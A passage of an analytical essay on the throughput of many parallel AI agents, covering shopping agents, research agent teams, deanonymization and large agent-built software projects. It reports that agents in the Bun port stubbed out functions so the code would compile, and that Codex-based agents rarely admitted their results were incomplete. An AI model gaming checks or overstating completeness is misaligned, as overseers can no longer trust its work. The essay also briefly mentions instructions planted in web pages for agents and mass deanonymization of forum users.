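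This helps someone who sends one assistant to buy one pair of shoes, but it probably helps much less with mass ordering. A thousand copies of the assistant would normally run in a data centre and contact the shop from there, and Ropes & Gray warn that the result might differ if the agent's servers contact the shop directly.

The ruling also left shops free to enforce their terms of service, as LinkedIn did with its user agreement in an earlier case. The data company hiQ won an appeals ruling that collecting public LinkedIn profiles was not hacking, but a lower court then found that it had broken the user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

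Amazon has since relied more on its terms. On 20 September it began blocking Meta's Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon wants outside agents to operate openly and to respect a shop's decision not to take part, as it says food delivery apps do with restaurants. Amazon also says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at the launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods.

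Amazon also has commercial reasons to object to shopping agents. Agents skip its personalised product pages, and eMarketer's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports Amazon's complaint that it must filter out their visits before charging advertisers. An agent that ignores advertisements saves the customer money at Amazon's expense, so the conflict would remain even if agents behaved better. However, the appeals court thought that a ban on Perplexity's assistant would harm consumer choice.

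The dispute is still open. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that on 1 December a judge cut parts of that complaint but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. For now, no general rule requires American shops to admit agents, and a shop that wants to keep them out can change its terms, block them, or limit how many requests each account may send. A limit per account removes most of the advantage an agent gets from running a thousand copies, while barely affecting a person with one shopping list.

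## Searching and reading

Copies of an agent can search the public web without credit or anyone answering a phone, so they face fewer outside limits when searching than when calling or buying. People already had fast search before agents existed, so the fair comparison is with a person using a search engine.

### What search engines had already done

A search engine visits pages in advance and builds an index of their contents. The engine checks only this index when someone enters a query, so anyone with a browser can search billions of pages in under a second. Agents mostly rely on the same indexes. Lee and colleagues, who merged the work of eight copies in the experiment described earlier, gave their agents Google's results for most of the tests.

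A person using a search engine still has to read the pages, and this takes most of the time. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang et al., 2025) contains 200 tasks adapted from real users' questions, each requiring a complete table of facts. One task is to list the date, name, country, city and venue of every Taylor Swift concert from 2010 to May 2025, which makes 533 rows. On 100 of these tasks, people averaged 2.33 hours and 44 web pages per task, or about three minutes per page.

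At $30 an hour, such a table costs about $70 in wages. If a page has 5,000 tokens, an agent can read 44 pages once for about 40 cents at the average token price used earlier. The actual cost would be several times higher, because an agent rereads its history at every step, but it would still be cheap. Copies can also read all the pages at the same time. Agents therefore add the most to a search engine by reading the pages it finds.

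In 2025, agents barely used this advantage. In Wong and colleagues' tests, single agents opened an average of one to six pages per task, and teams opened five to sixteen. They also saw summaries of other pages in the search results, but still read far less than people did. They often gave up after one failed search and answered from incomplete information. The agents could easily have read more, but they judged badly when to stop.

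### How a research agent splits a question

A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, which is called its context. The 44 pages in the example come to 220,000 tokens, slightly more than the 200,000 that fit in the context of the system described in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). That system divides the reading among several agents:

1. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context, so that it survives if the context overflows.
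2. The lead writes a task for each sub-agent, a copy that handles one part of the question. The task states what to find, which tools and sources to use, what form the answer should take and where the task ends.
3. The sub-agents search and read at the same time, each in its own context. After each result, they decide what to look for next.
4. Each sub-agent sends back its findings. The lead merges them and decides whether to start more sub-agents.
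5. Another agent goes through the finished report and matches its claims to their sources.

Suppose ten sub-agents each read 35 pages and send back 1,000 tokens. Together they read 1.75 million tokens, nearly nine times what fits in one context window, while the lead agent has to read only 10,000.

This helps only if the work can be divided into clearly separate tasks. In an early version of Anthropic's system, the lead agent gave its sub-agents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's research on 2025 supply chains. The lead agent also started as many as 50 sub-agents for simple questions. Anthropic responded with explicit rules, such as using one agent for a simple fact and more than ten for complex research.

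The lead agent in this system normally starts three to five sub-agents at a time and waits for the slowest to finish. The Chinese company Moonshot AI uses many more sub-agents with its Kimi models. Its *Agent Swarm* gives an example in which 300 sub-agents searched for the top three creators in each of 100 kinds of YouTube channel. This is still far from thousands of copies working on one question, and few questions have thousands of separate parts.

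### What the merge loses

The lead agent sees only what the sub-agents wrote, so any detail they left out is lost unless someone goes back to the sources.

Lee and colleagues measured this loss on open-ended research tasks. They had a model summarise each of eight runs and write one report from the summaries. With GLM-4.7-Flash, the merged report scored 31.7, while a single run averaged 37.5. With Qwen3.5, the merged report scored three points lower than a single run, and with MiniMax-M2.5 it scored less than one point higher. The checking agent described earlier, which could search the full records, beat a single run by five to nine points with all three models. Summarising also added 41% to the cost of the runs, far more than the checking agent did. All eight runs had the same task, so the loss could be larger or smaller when each sub-agent has its own part.

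Wrong claims can also survive the merge, because a misread figure looks the same in a sub-agent's report as a correct one. Sending the lead the right page may not be enough to correct the error. Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, showed models their own wrong answers together with passages that contained the right answer. A confident earlier answer reduced the accuracy of Nemotron, an open model, by 16 percentage points, and by 33 points if the user insisted on it. The accuracy of gpt-oss, another open model, fell by 13 points when the user insisted, though it declined to answer more often than it repeated the mistake. The study tested models correcting their own answers, but a lead that has already accepted a sub-agent's wrong report is in a similar position.

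The lead can also make the mistake at the start, by misunderstanding the question. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* describes DiscoBench, a test of 211 research tasks with ambiguities, such as a description that fits two people. Agents may ask the user which person is meant, but they often guess and then search thoroughly for facts about the wrong one. The best of eleven models completed 43.1% of the tasks when not warned about ambiguity. If a lead guesses wrong before it divides the work, every sub-agent researches the wrong person, and their reports agree with each other.

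### How much teams of searchers gain

Anthropic reports that, on its internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. For example, the team listed the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched one company after another and failed. Running agents in parallel also reduced the time needed to answer complex questions by up to 90%.

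However, the team used far more text. According to Anthropic, a lone agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about fifteen times as many, so the team costs nearly four times as much as the lone agent at the same price per token. On BrowseComp, the test of obscure facts, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in Anthropic's results. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from reading more, and a lone agent that could read as much might do as well.

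Moonshot's results support this suspicion. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares a lone agent with a swarm, in which the lead has learned through training when to create sub-agents. The table adds results for OpenAI's o3 from Wong and colleagues and for Kimi K2.6 from AgentWiki, an online reference site. The scores for single facts are F1 scores, which combine precision P (the share of the returned facts that are right) and recall R (the share of the right facts that the agent returned):

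F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Model and test | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| Kimi K2.6, BrowseComp | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| Kimi K2.5, WideSearch, single facts | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| o3, WideSearch, single facts | 52.6% | 57.3% |
| o3, WideSearch, whole tables | 4.5% | 5.1% |

Most of the K2.5 swarm's 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp came from getting around the context limit, which one agent can also do by working for longer. A single K2.5 agent that discarded its old search results each time its context filled up scored 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the swarm.

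The swarm's clearer advantage was speed. On WideSearch, it reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and the speedup grew as the target score rose. When the target for individual facts rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time roughly quadrupled, but the swarm reached 70% in less time than the single agent took to reach 30%. Running a hundred sub-agents, the most K2.5 can run, doesn't make a search a hundred times faster, because the lead agent still has to plan the work, wait for results and merge them.

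Scores on BrowseComp have risen quickly. OpenAI reports scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the software company Vellum. When OpenAI created the test in 2025, its human testers gave up on about 70% of the questions after two hours of searching.

Part of the models' score comes from memory, though. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a study in which MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions without search tools. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a single run of the same model with search tools answered about 50% of a sample, so searching may have added little, although the two set-ups differed. Models trained after BrowseComp came out had more chance to absorb its answers, so scores above 90% probably overstate how well agents search.

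The same researchers then gave the tools back but removed every page that supported the right answer. MiniMax M2.5 fell to 8%, far below its score without tools, because it abandoned many answers it had known when it found no confirmation. When agents did find relevant evidence, they used it less than a third of the time. To test searching without the help of memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that each depended on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. According to The Decoder, the models performed far worse on questions that went beyond what they already knew.

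### Why correct facts can make a wrong table

WideSearch counts a table as right only if every cell is right and no row is missing or extra. If each of n cells is right with probability p, and errors are independent, then

chance that the whole table is right = p^n

At 99% accuracy per cell, a table of 200 cells is entirely right about 13% of the time (0.99^200). Getting half of such tables entirely right would require about 99.65% accuracy per cell. WideSearch's English tables average about 940 cells. At 99% accuracy per cell, only about one in 12,500 tables of that size would be entirely right.

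Real errors are not independent, so the results are less extreme. People who worked alone on 20 of the tasks scored 82.4% on single facts and got 20% of the tables entirely right. If errors at that rate were independent, a perfect table would be practically impossible. Their errors were probably concentrated in certain tables, where they missed whole blocks of rows. A team of o3 agents got 5.1% of the tables entirely right, the best result of any system in 2025. Kimi K2.5's swarm has since come close to the human score for single facts, but that is weak evidence of how often it gets a whole table right.

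Running more copies and keeping the best table doesn't solve the problem. Wong and colleagues ran an older model, Kimi K2, up to 128 times per task. Its best tables scored almost 80% on single facts, but even with 128 attempts it produced a perfect table for fewer than 20% of the tasks.

Comparing the tables cell by cell should work much better. If three copies each fill in a cell with 99% accuracy and independent errors, the majority can be wrong only if at least two copies are, which happens in about three cells in 10,000. A table of 200 cells would then be entirely right 94% of the time. Wong and colleagues report that people who check each other's work can get nearly all the tables right. Copies of one model would gain less because they share many mistakes, and voting can't add a row that none of them found.

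Lee and colleagues found a smaller gain on DeepSearchQA, where they counted an answer as right only if it listed every correct item and nothing else. Merging eight runs raised GLM-4.7-Flash's accuracy from 32% to 49% and MiniMax-M2.5's from 54% to 65%.

Completeness matters more for some uses than others. Someone choosing a university can tolerate one wrong table cell in a hundred, but a lawyer who misses one case may lose. *MExAS* (Wolfson, 2026) tested whether agents could find every relevant answer in ten collections of documents from law, medicine, programming and fact-checking. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, had an F1 score of 64.4%, about what an agent would score if 90% of the answers it returned were correct but it found only half of the relevant ones. Agents built on OpenAI's Codex software rarely said that their results might be incomplete, even when they had reviewed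 less than half of the documents.

Many copies could largely avoid this failure. An ordinary program can give every document to a separate copy with the same question, so that no agent has to decide when to stop. With 10,000 documents of 5,000 tokens each, this would cost about $88 at the average token price. If 50 documents are relevant and the copies wrongly accept 1% of the rest, they would return about 150 documents, two thirds of them irrelevant. A second, more careful reading of those 150 would cost little more than a dollar. Few people could afford to have 10,000 documents read for one question, so throughput provides something that a search engine doesn't. But this works only if the program already has all the documents, which it doesn't for the open web.

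### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Many people write online under invented names. Their posts may contain enough clues to identify them, such as a profession, a former employer and a hobby, but until recently somebody had to spend hours putting those clues together. Most people were protected because few were worth that effort.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this protection holds against AI agents. The researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real identities, removed the names and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent to work out who each person was. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and declined to name almost all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers did not release the agent or its instructions, to prevent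 misuse.

An investigator who needed three hours per account would take about fifteen working years to go through 10,000 accounts and cost $900,000 in wages. Copies of the agent could do the same work in a day for between $10,000 and $40,000. Lermen and colleagues stress that a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues, so the agent has no superhuman insight. But somebody can now investigate thousands of people without first having a reason to suspect any of them. Of the activities considered so far, this is probably the clearest case of throughput alone giving a new power.

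The success rate would be lower for people who try to stay anonymous, since everyone in the main test had published their identity. A more realistic test used partly redacted interviews in which 125 scientists had described how they use AI. The researchers tried to identify 33 of the scientists, and the agent named 11. Nine of those names appeared to be correct, though nobody could confirm them with certainty.

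Lower success would also make the names less reliable. In the main test, the agent named the wrong person for about 7% of the accounts. Lermen and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated system should not make more wrong guesses about harder accounts. But if the agent still named the wrong person for 7% of accounts and the right one for only 15%, about a third of the names it gave would be wrong. An employer or government that acted on the list without checking it could do great harm.

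### How websites respond

Like Amazon, other websites can lose advertising income when agents visit instead of people, and the visits still take up server capacity. The oldest defence is the robots.txt file, which lists the pages that programs should not visit, but programs can ignore it. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers (programs that collect pages for AI companies) by default for new customers. It also began testing a system that lets sites charge crawlers for each page.

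Such charges would probably not stop an agent that reads selectively. At a hypothetical one cent per page, the 44 pages behind a WideSearch table would cost 44 cents, about as much as it costs to have the agent read them once. Blocking is a bigger problem, particularly when the table has to be complete. If each of the 44 pages has a 2% chance of being closed to agents, the agent can open all of them only 41% of the time. It may find the missing facts elsewhere. WideSearch doesn't test this difficulty, because its tasks use only facts that anyone can reach through a search engine.

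Websites can limit requests per account, as shops do. At one page per second, reading 100,000 pages from a single site takes about 28 hours, however many copies share the account. If the pages are spread evenly over a thousand sites with the same limit, a thousand copies can read them in under two minutes. Parallel reading is therefore better suited to answering questions about the whole web than to copying one large database.

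Companies can also withdraw the search services that agents rely on. The agents in WideSearch used a search service that Microsoft sold to developers, and Microsoft shut it down in August 2025. When that happens, an agent's developer has to find another supplier or build a search index, which is far harder than running more copies of the agent.

Other sites let agents in but give them misleading material. In March 2025 Cloudflare introduced a tool that wastes unwelcome crawlers' time by leading them into a maze of AI-generated pages. Ordinary commercial pages can also mislead agents unintentionally. Anthropic noticed that its early research agents preferred content farms to academic papers and expert blogs that ranked lower in search results. Content farms are sites that publish cheap articles designed to rank high. Instructions about source quality helped correct this preference.

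A false page can do more harm to a team than to a single reader. If ten websites copy the same wrong figure and ten sub-agents each read a different site, the lead receives ten reports that appear to confirm each other. Site owners can also plant instructions for agents in their pages, as dishonest sellers did in the simulated market. A lead that reads only the sub-agents' reports couldn't easily notice either problem. It would have to trace each claim to its original source, which may be a page that agents can't open or a person who has to be phoned.

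## Engineering work done by many agents

An agent that can write software can build better ways to make calls, place orders and search. Matt Cortland's survey of Irish pub prices saved roughly $1,000 worth of calling, but the time he spent preparing it may have been worth more than that. If an agent had done the preparation in ten hours at $22.50 an hour, it would have cost $225, and the first survey would have saved about $775. Every later survey could have reused the software.

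Ordinary programs also cost far less to run than agents. An agent that reads a million shop pages of 5,000 tokens each costs about $8,750 at the average token price used earlier. If the pages share a few fixed layouts, the agent can instead write a scraper (a program that copies particular facts from web pages) to collect the million prices for almost nothing. It can also write a test that flags any price below half the usual level, which would catch many of the errors that rise to the top of a long list of quotes. Anyone can then repeat and check the process. But a faulty program, such as Knight Capital's order router, repeats its mistakes just as easily.

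Many agents can also share programming work. Three large software projects from 2026 show what such teams can build. Physical engineering has its own delays, which are covered in "Whether throughput and engineering skill together make a step change".

### Translating Bun into Rust

Bun is a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to arrange for the program to release memory it no longer needs. If they forget, the program gradually uses up the computer's memory, and if it releases the same memory twice, it can crash. Rust's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects many of these mistakes. In May 2026 Sumner had Claude agents translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun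 in Rust*, describes roughly these steps:

1. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then worked out when the program should release each piece of memory and recorded the answers in a table.
2. The agents translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial.
3. They translated the rest. In each group of four agents, one wrote the code, two looked for faults and one applied the corrections.
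4. They worked through about 16,000 errors that the compiler reported.
5. They ran Bun's tests and fixed whatever failed, until the whole suite passed on six combinations of operating system and processor.

At the peak, 64 agents worked in 16 such groups, so three quarters of them were checking or correcting code. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were instructed to assume the code was wrong. For example, they caught code that released memory while another part of the program was still using it. The reviewers used the same model as the writer, so they could miss the same mistakes, but the compiler and the tests did not depend on the model.

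In Bun's Rust rewrite, testing and cleanup took longer than writing the code. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours. Most of the remaining eight days went to tests and cleanup.

The agents' work cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At 2,000 working hours a year each, that is 6,000 hours, so the agents cost $27.50 for every engineer-hour they replaced, not counting Sumner's own time. If all 64 agents had worked day and night for the 11 days, they would have worked about 16,900 hours, and each of those hours would have replaced only about 21 minutes of an engineer's time. The agents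 were often idle, partly because a slow disk froze the machine for minutes at a time, so each hour they actually worked probably replaced more than that. Even so, the port was fast mainly because there were many agents and they worked through the night.

The verifier was an existing suite of about 60,000 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million separate checks on one of the systems. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) considers it crucial that the suite was written in TypeScript, not Zig, because it could then be used to test both versions.

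The translation passed every test, but the Bun team has since found and fixed 19 faults that it introduced, most of them in code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, a Zig check called "assert" always runs the code inside its brackets. The agents translated it into a similar Rust check that the compiler leaves out of the version users receive, so that version skipped a step the program needed, while versions built for testing still worked.

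One engineer supervised the port, watching the agents for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code himself. Early on, agents sharing a folder kept undoing each other's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, some agents got the code to compile by replacing functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. One person can supervise many agents this way because each correction applies to all of them.

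Sumner says that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version of Bun since June. Willison (2026) found supporting evidence in his copy of Claude Code, which contained an unreleased Bun version number.

### A compiler and a browser

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes Anthropic's other large build, in which 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch. The work took two weeks, cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

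The agents had no manager. Each claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the software that tracks changes to the code made the second one choose another. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' working environment. He writes that the verifier must be "nearly perfect", or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

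Running 16 agents in parallel worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, since each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents reached the core of Linux, which is a single huge program. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so they achieved no more than one agent would have.

Carlini solved this with GCC, a long-established C compiler. His new test compiled a random selection of the Linux files with the agents' compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting system failed, the problem was in the files compiled by the agents' compiler, and further tests could narrow it down. Agents with different selections found different bugs, so they could again work in parallel. The test didn't find every bug, because some pairs of files failed together even though each file worked on its own, and finding those pairs required a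 further search.

The compiler passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites, but the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. It also needs GCC for an early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own code for that stage is over 60 KB and Linux allows only 32 KB. Near the end of the project, new features often broke existing ones. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but didn't fully succeed, and he thinks the project had nearly reached the model's limits. If so, running more copies of the model would probably not have helped much, although a better model might have.

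Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Willison highlights, among other points, Lattner's view that design and stewardship matter more once AI can do the implementation.

The third project used far more agents. In January 2026 Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had agents build a web browser called FastRender. At the peak about 2,000 agents were running, and they recorded nearly 30,000 changes (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). Planning agents created tasks and worker agents carried them out. At the end of each cycle, another agent judged whether the project was complete (Willison, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*).

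In *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, Goldman (2026) quotes Cursor's chief executive as saying that the browser "kind of works" after a week without human intervention. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Wilson Lin writes that Cursor never meant outsiders to use the browser and expected imperfections.

| | Bun port | C compiler | FastRender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agents at once | 64 | 16 | about 2,000 |
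| Time | 11 days | two weeks | about a week |
| Lines of code | about 1 million | 100,000 | over 1 million |
| Cost or tokens | $165,000 | just under $20,000 | trillions of tokens |
| Main check | existing test suite | compiler tests and GCC | a judging agent |
| Human role | one engineer watching and correcting | one researcher designing the tests | none during the week |
| Result | in use | works, with gaps | "kind of works" |

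Two trillion tokens would cost $3.5 million at the average token price. The Bun agents produced a similar amount of code while processing about 79 billion tokens, most of them stored text reread at a discount.

The project with the strongest verifier produced the best product, and the project with the most agents produced the least finished one. This is weak evidence, since the three projects used different models and Bun's agents had a working program to copy. Another Cursor project fits the pattern, though. Its agents spent more than three weeks converting part of the company's own product to a different software framework, adding 266,000 lines. The Decoder reports that the result passed the automated tests but still needed thorough human review.

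### When a team does worse than one agent

The agents stuck on the core of Linux were at least no worse than a single agent. Sometimes a team does worse. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, alone and in four kinds of team:

- independent teams, whose members work separately and whose answers a program joins together without comparing them
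- centralised teams, in which a lead agent divides the work and checks the results
- decentralised teams, whose members discuss the task until they agree
- hybrid teams, which have a lead agent but let members talk to each other too

Each team had at most four members and the same total computing budget as a lone agent. The table shows five of the six tasks, with changes relative to the lone agent's success rate.

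| Task | Lone agent's success | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −2.1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −39.1% |

Financial analysis divides easily among agents. One can study news and regulation while a second reads the company's filings and a third looks at its operations. Planning in Minecraft, however, is mostly serial. To make a stone wall, a lone agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A team had one agent handle the recipe, a second check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third craft the wall. The team used part of its budget on messages, although the job needed only three steps.

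Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to hurt once a lone agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because the little improvement still possible doesn't outweigh the burden of coordination. This threshold is only a rough guide. A lone agent succeeded on about 35% of both the financial tasks and the sixth kind, which involved typing commands to a computer, but centralised teams did 80.8% better than the lone agent on the financial tasks and 19.2% worse on the command tasks. Whether a task divides into parts seems to matter more than how hard it is.

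Kim and colleagues calculated an "error amplification" factor for each of the four kinds of team: 17.2 for independent, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised. The factor estimates how much extra work comes from failures of coordination, so 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many mistakes. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times as often as lone agents, which failed on 53%. The ordering is plausible because a lead agent can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer, but the factor did not significantly predict success once the researchers controlled for other measures of coordination.

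Kim and colleagues compared one agent with several on equal computing budgets, which limits what their study shows about throughput. A buyer with a thousand copies normally wants to spend more computing in the same amount of time. A team that is 5% worse per token could still be worth having if it finishes in a third of the time, but the study did not test this. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, described under "What many attempts can buy", teams of ten usually beat lone agents when each approach had 100 agents in total.

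The result for software bugs is also weak evidence about large builds. It comes from 20 bug reports for each combination of model and team, and each report is a small job with few separate parts. Translating 1,448 files is a different kind of work, though both are software engineering.

### Working out when to divide a task

Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, turn this into a rule. They identify two costs that a lone agent avoids. Each new agent has to rediscover things the lead agent already knows, which they call re-exploration. Somebody also has to reconcile results that don't fit together, such as two parts of a program that use different names for the same thing, which they call alignment. For a group of tasks that don't depend on each other, working in parallel saves time if

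sum of all task times > longest task time + re-exploration + alignment

Suppose four tasks would take 10, 8, 6 and 6 minutes. One agent needs 30 minutes, and four agents need 10 minutes plus the two overheads, so dividing the work saves time if the overheads total less than 20 minutes. If the tasks take 24, 2, 2 and 2 minutes, one agent still needs 30 minutes, but the overheads must total less than 6. Adding agents doesn't shorten the longest task, and it may increase both overheads.

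To apply the rule, a system has to predict how long each task will take, but language models do this badly. They tend to give the time a person would need, so they may say a job will take days when they can finish it in minutes. Lin and colleagues therefore ask the model how many tokens each task will produce, which it predicts much better. Their system, SquidAgent, divides a group of tasks only if the predicted saving exceeds a safety margin.

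Each worker starts as a copy of the lead agent's conversation, so it already knows what the lead has read and decided. A human team has to brief a new colleague, who usually still misses something. This is probably the clearest coordination advantage that copies of an agent have over a human organisation. Before the workers start, the lead also writes down shared conventions, much as Sumner's guide gave all the agents the same way to translate a given Zig pattern.

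Across nine tasks, SquidAgent finished 2.6 times faster on average than Claude Code, and it produced output at twice the rate of the best competing team system. These gains are useful but far smaller than the number of available copies might suggest. The token count leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for tools, and in a large software project, running tests may take much of the time. Nor can the token count be used to predict how long an agent will wait on hold with a supplier.

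### Dividing a long plan

A stronger objection holds that splitting a long plan among several agents is always worse than letting one agent retry the whole plan. It starts from the way an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of finishing a task of t hours = 0.5^((t/H)^κ)

H is the agent's time horizon at 50% success, and κ describes how the risk of failure changes during a task. If κ is 1, the agent is equally likely to fail in every hour. If κ is below 1, the risk is highest early on and falls steadily the longer the agent works without failing. Gus Hamilton analyzed METR's data and estimated κ at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, with wide uncertainty.

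With H = 40 hours and κ = 0.7, one agent finishes a 160-hour plan 16% of the time. If the plan is split equally among ten agents, each finishes its 16 hours 69% of the time, but all ten must succeed, which happens only 2.6% of the time (0.694^10). Splitting the plan lowers the odds because every new agent has to go through the risky early stretch again. If the single agent instead makes ten attempts at the whole plan, at least one succeeds 83% of the time.

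The arithmetic is right, but the comparison lets the single agent retry and gives the ten agents only one attempt each. Suppose instead that somebody can check each part when it is finished and have an agent redo it if it failed. The average cost of a success is then much lower for the divided plan:

| | Whole plan, retried | Ten parts, each checked and retried |
|---|---|---|
| Average agent-hours until success | about 1,000 | about 230 |
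| Average time with ten copies, if the parts are independent | about 190 hours | about 48 hours |

Dividing the plan also helps if each part depends on the one before. Ten copies can all attempt the first part, pass on a successful version and then all attempt the second. This takes 160 hours and 1,600 agent-hours, the same as ten simultaneous attempts at the whole plan. If failures are independent, the divided plan fails less than once in 10,000 tries, whereas ten attempts at the whole plan all fail 17% of the time. Copies of one model share many failures, so both methods would do worse in practice.

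These figures assume a perfect check. If the check wrongly passes 10% of failures, the finished plan contains an undetected fault about a third of the time with either method. However, small parts are usually easier to check than a whole plan, which favours dividing the plan.

The objection therefore holds only when nobody can tell whether a part is right until the whole plan is finished, or when handing over the parts takes too much work. The Bun port shows that it does not always hold. If each of the port's 1,448 files had a 99% chance of being right the first time, there would be less than a one in a million chance that all of them were. The port worked because the agents could use the compiler and the tests to find which parts to fix.

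The assumption that agents become safer as they work is also doubtful for very long projects. Cursor found that its agents needed to start afresh periodically because they drifted from the task or became fixed on one approach. Handing the work to a new copy might reduce the risk for such agents.

### From more code to useful results

Agents have clearly increased the amount of code that people produce. He and colleagues (2026) put the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting review, at 2.09 times its baseline. That is a substantial increase in proposals, but the projects may not have improved by as much.

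According to MIT Sloan's summary of Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. With a 180% increase, each release involves about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8/1.3).

The gap has several possible explanations. Some of the extra code may be worth little, or each release may contain more improvements. Testing, review and decisions about what to build may also have become the bottleneck, as they did in Bun's port, where writing the code took two of the eleven days. The lack of extra downloads suggests that people also have only so much use for new software, however much agents can write.

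Counting releases may also greatly understate the gain when agents make it practical to do a job that nobody would otherwise have done. The Bun port led to one new version of one program, but Sumner reports that this version fixes 128 bugs that the old one still had. He says his team would never have spent a year on the port by hand, and would have kept fixing memory bugs one at a time.

Research is harder for agents because it has no test suite. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both of the agents' results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

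The test covered only two projects, and the judges were assessing rival answers to their own research questions. NeurIPS also rejects most submissions, so a rejection doesn't show that an agent is worse than a typical researcher. Newer models might do better. But this is the most direct test so far of the claim that engineering skill is what agents lack, since these agents had enough of it to complete the projects. Their work still lacked something the original researchers considered essential, and no program could have identified it before people read the work.

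## Whether throughput and engineering skill together make a step change

The agents whose papers the NeurIPS researchers rejected had enough engineering skill to finish the work, but something else held them back. In a project with physical parts, the obstacle may be a late delivery. The fourth premise is that capability jumps when agents gain engineering skill. Whether it does therefore depends on how much of a job engineering and throughput cover together, and on what the rest of the job requires.

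### A project that takes sixty days

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speedup S from dividing part of a job among N workers:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

Here f is the share of the original time that goes to divisible work, and 1 − f is the share that extra workers cannot shorten. S stays below 1/(1 − f) however large N becomes. If a quarter of a job divides perfectly, ten workers finish the job 1.29 times as fast as one, and a thousand finish it 1.33 times as fast.

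Suppose one engineer needs 60 days to build a new machine, and each stage has to wait for the one before. Many copies of an agent could do the searching and the supplier calls in a few hours, which the table rounds to zero. Engineering skill cuts the design work from 20 days to one.

| Days spent on | One engineer | Throughput only | Engineering skill only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
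| Supplier calls | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Design | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Delivery | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Testing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 45 | 41 | 26 |
| Speedup | 1 | 1.33 | 1.46 | 2.31 |

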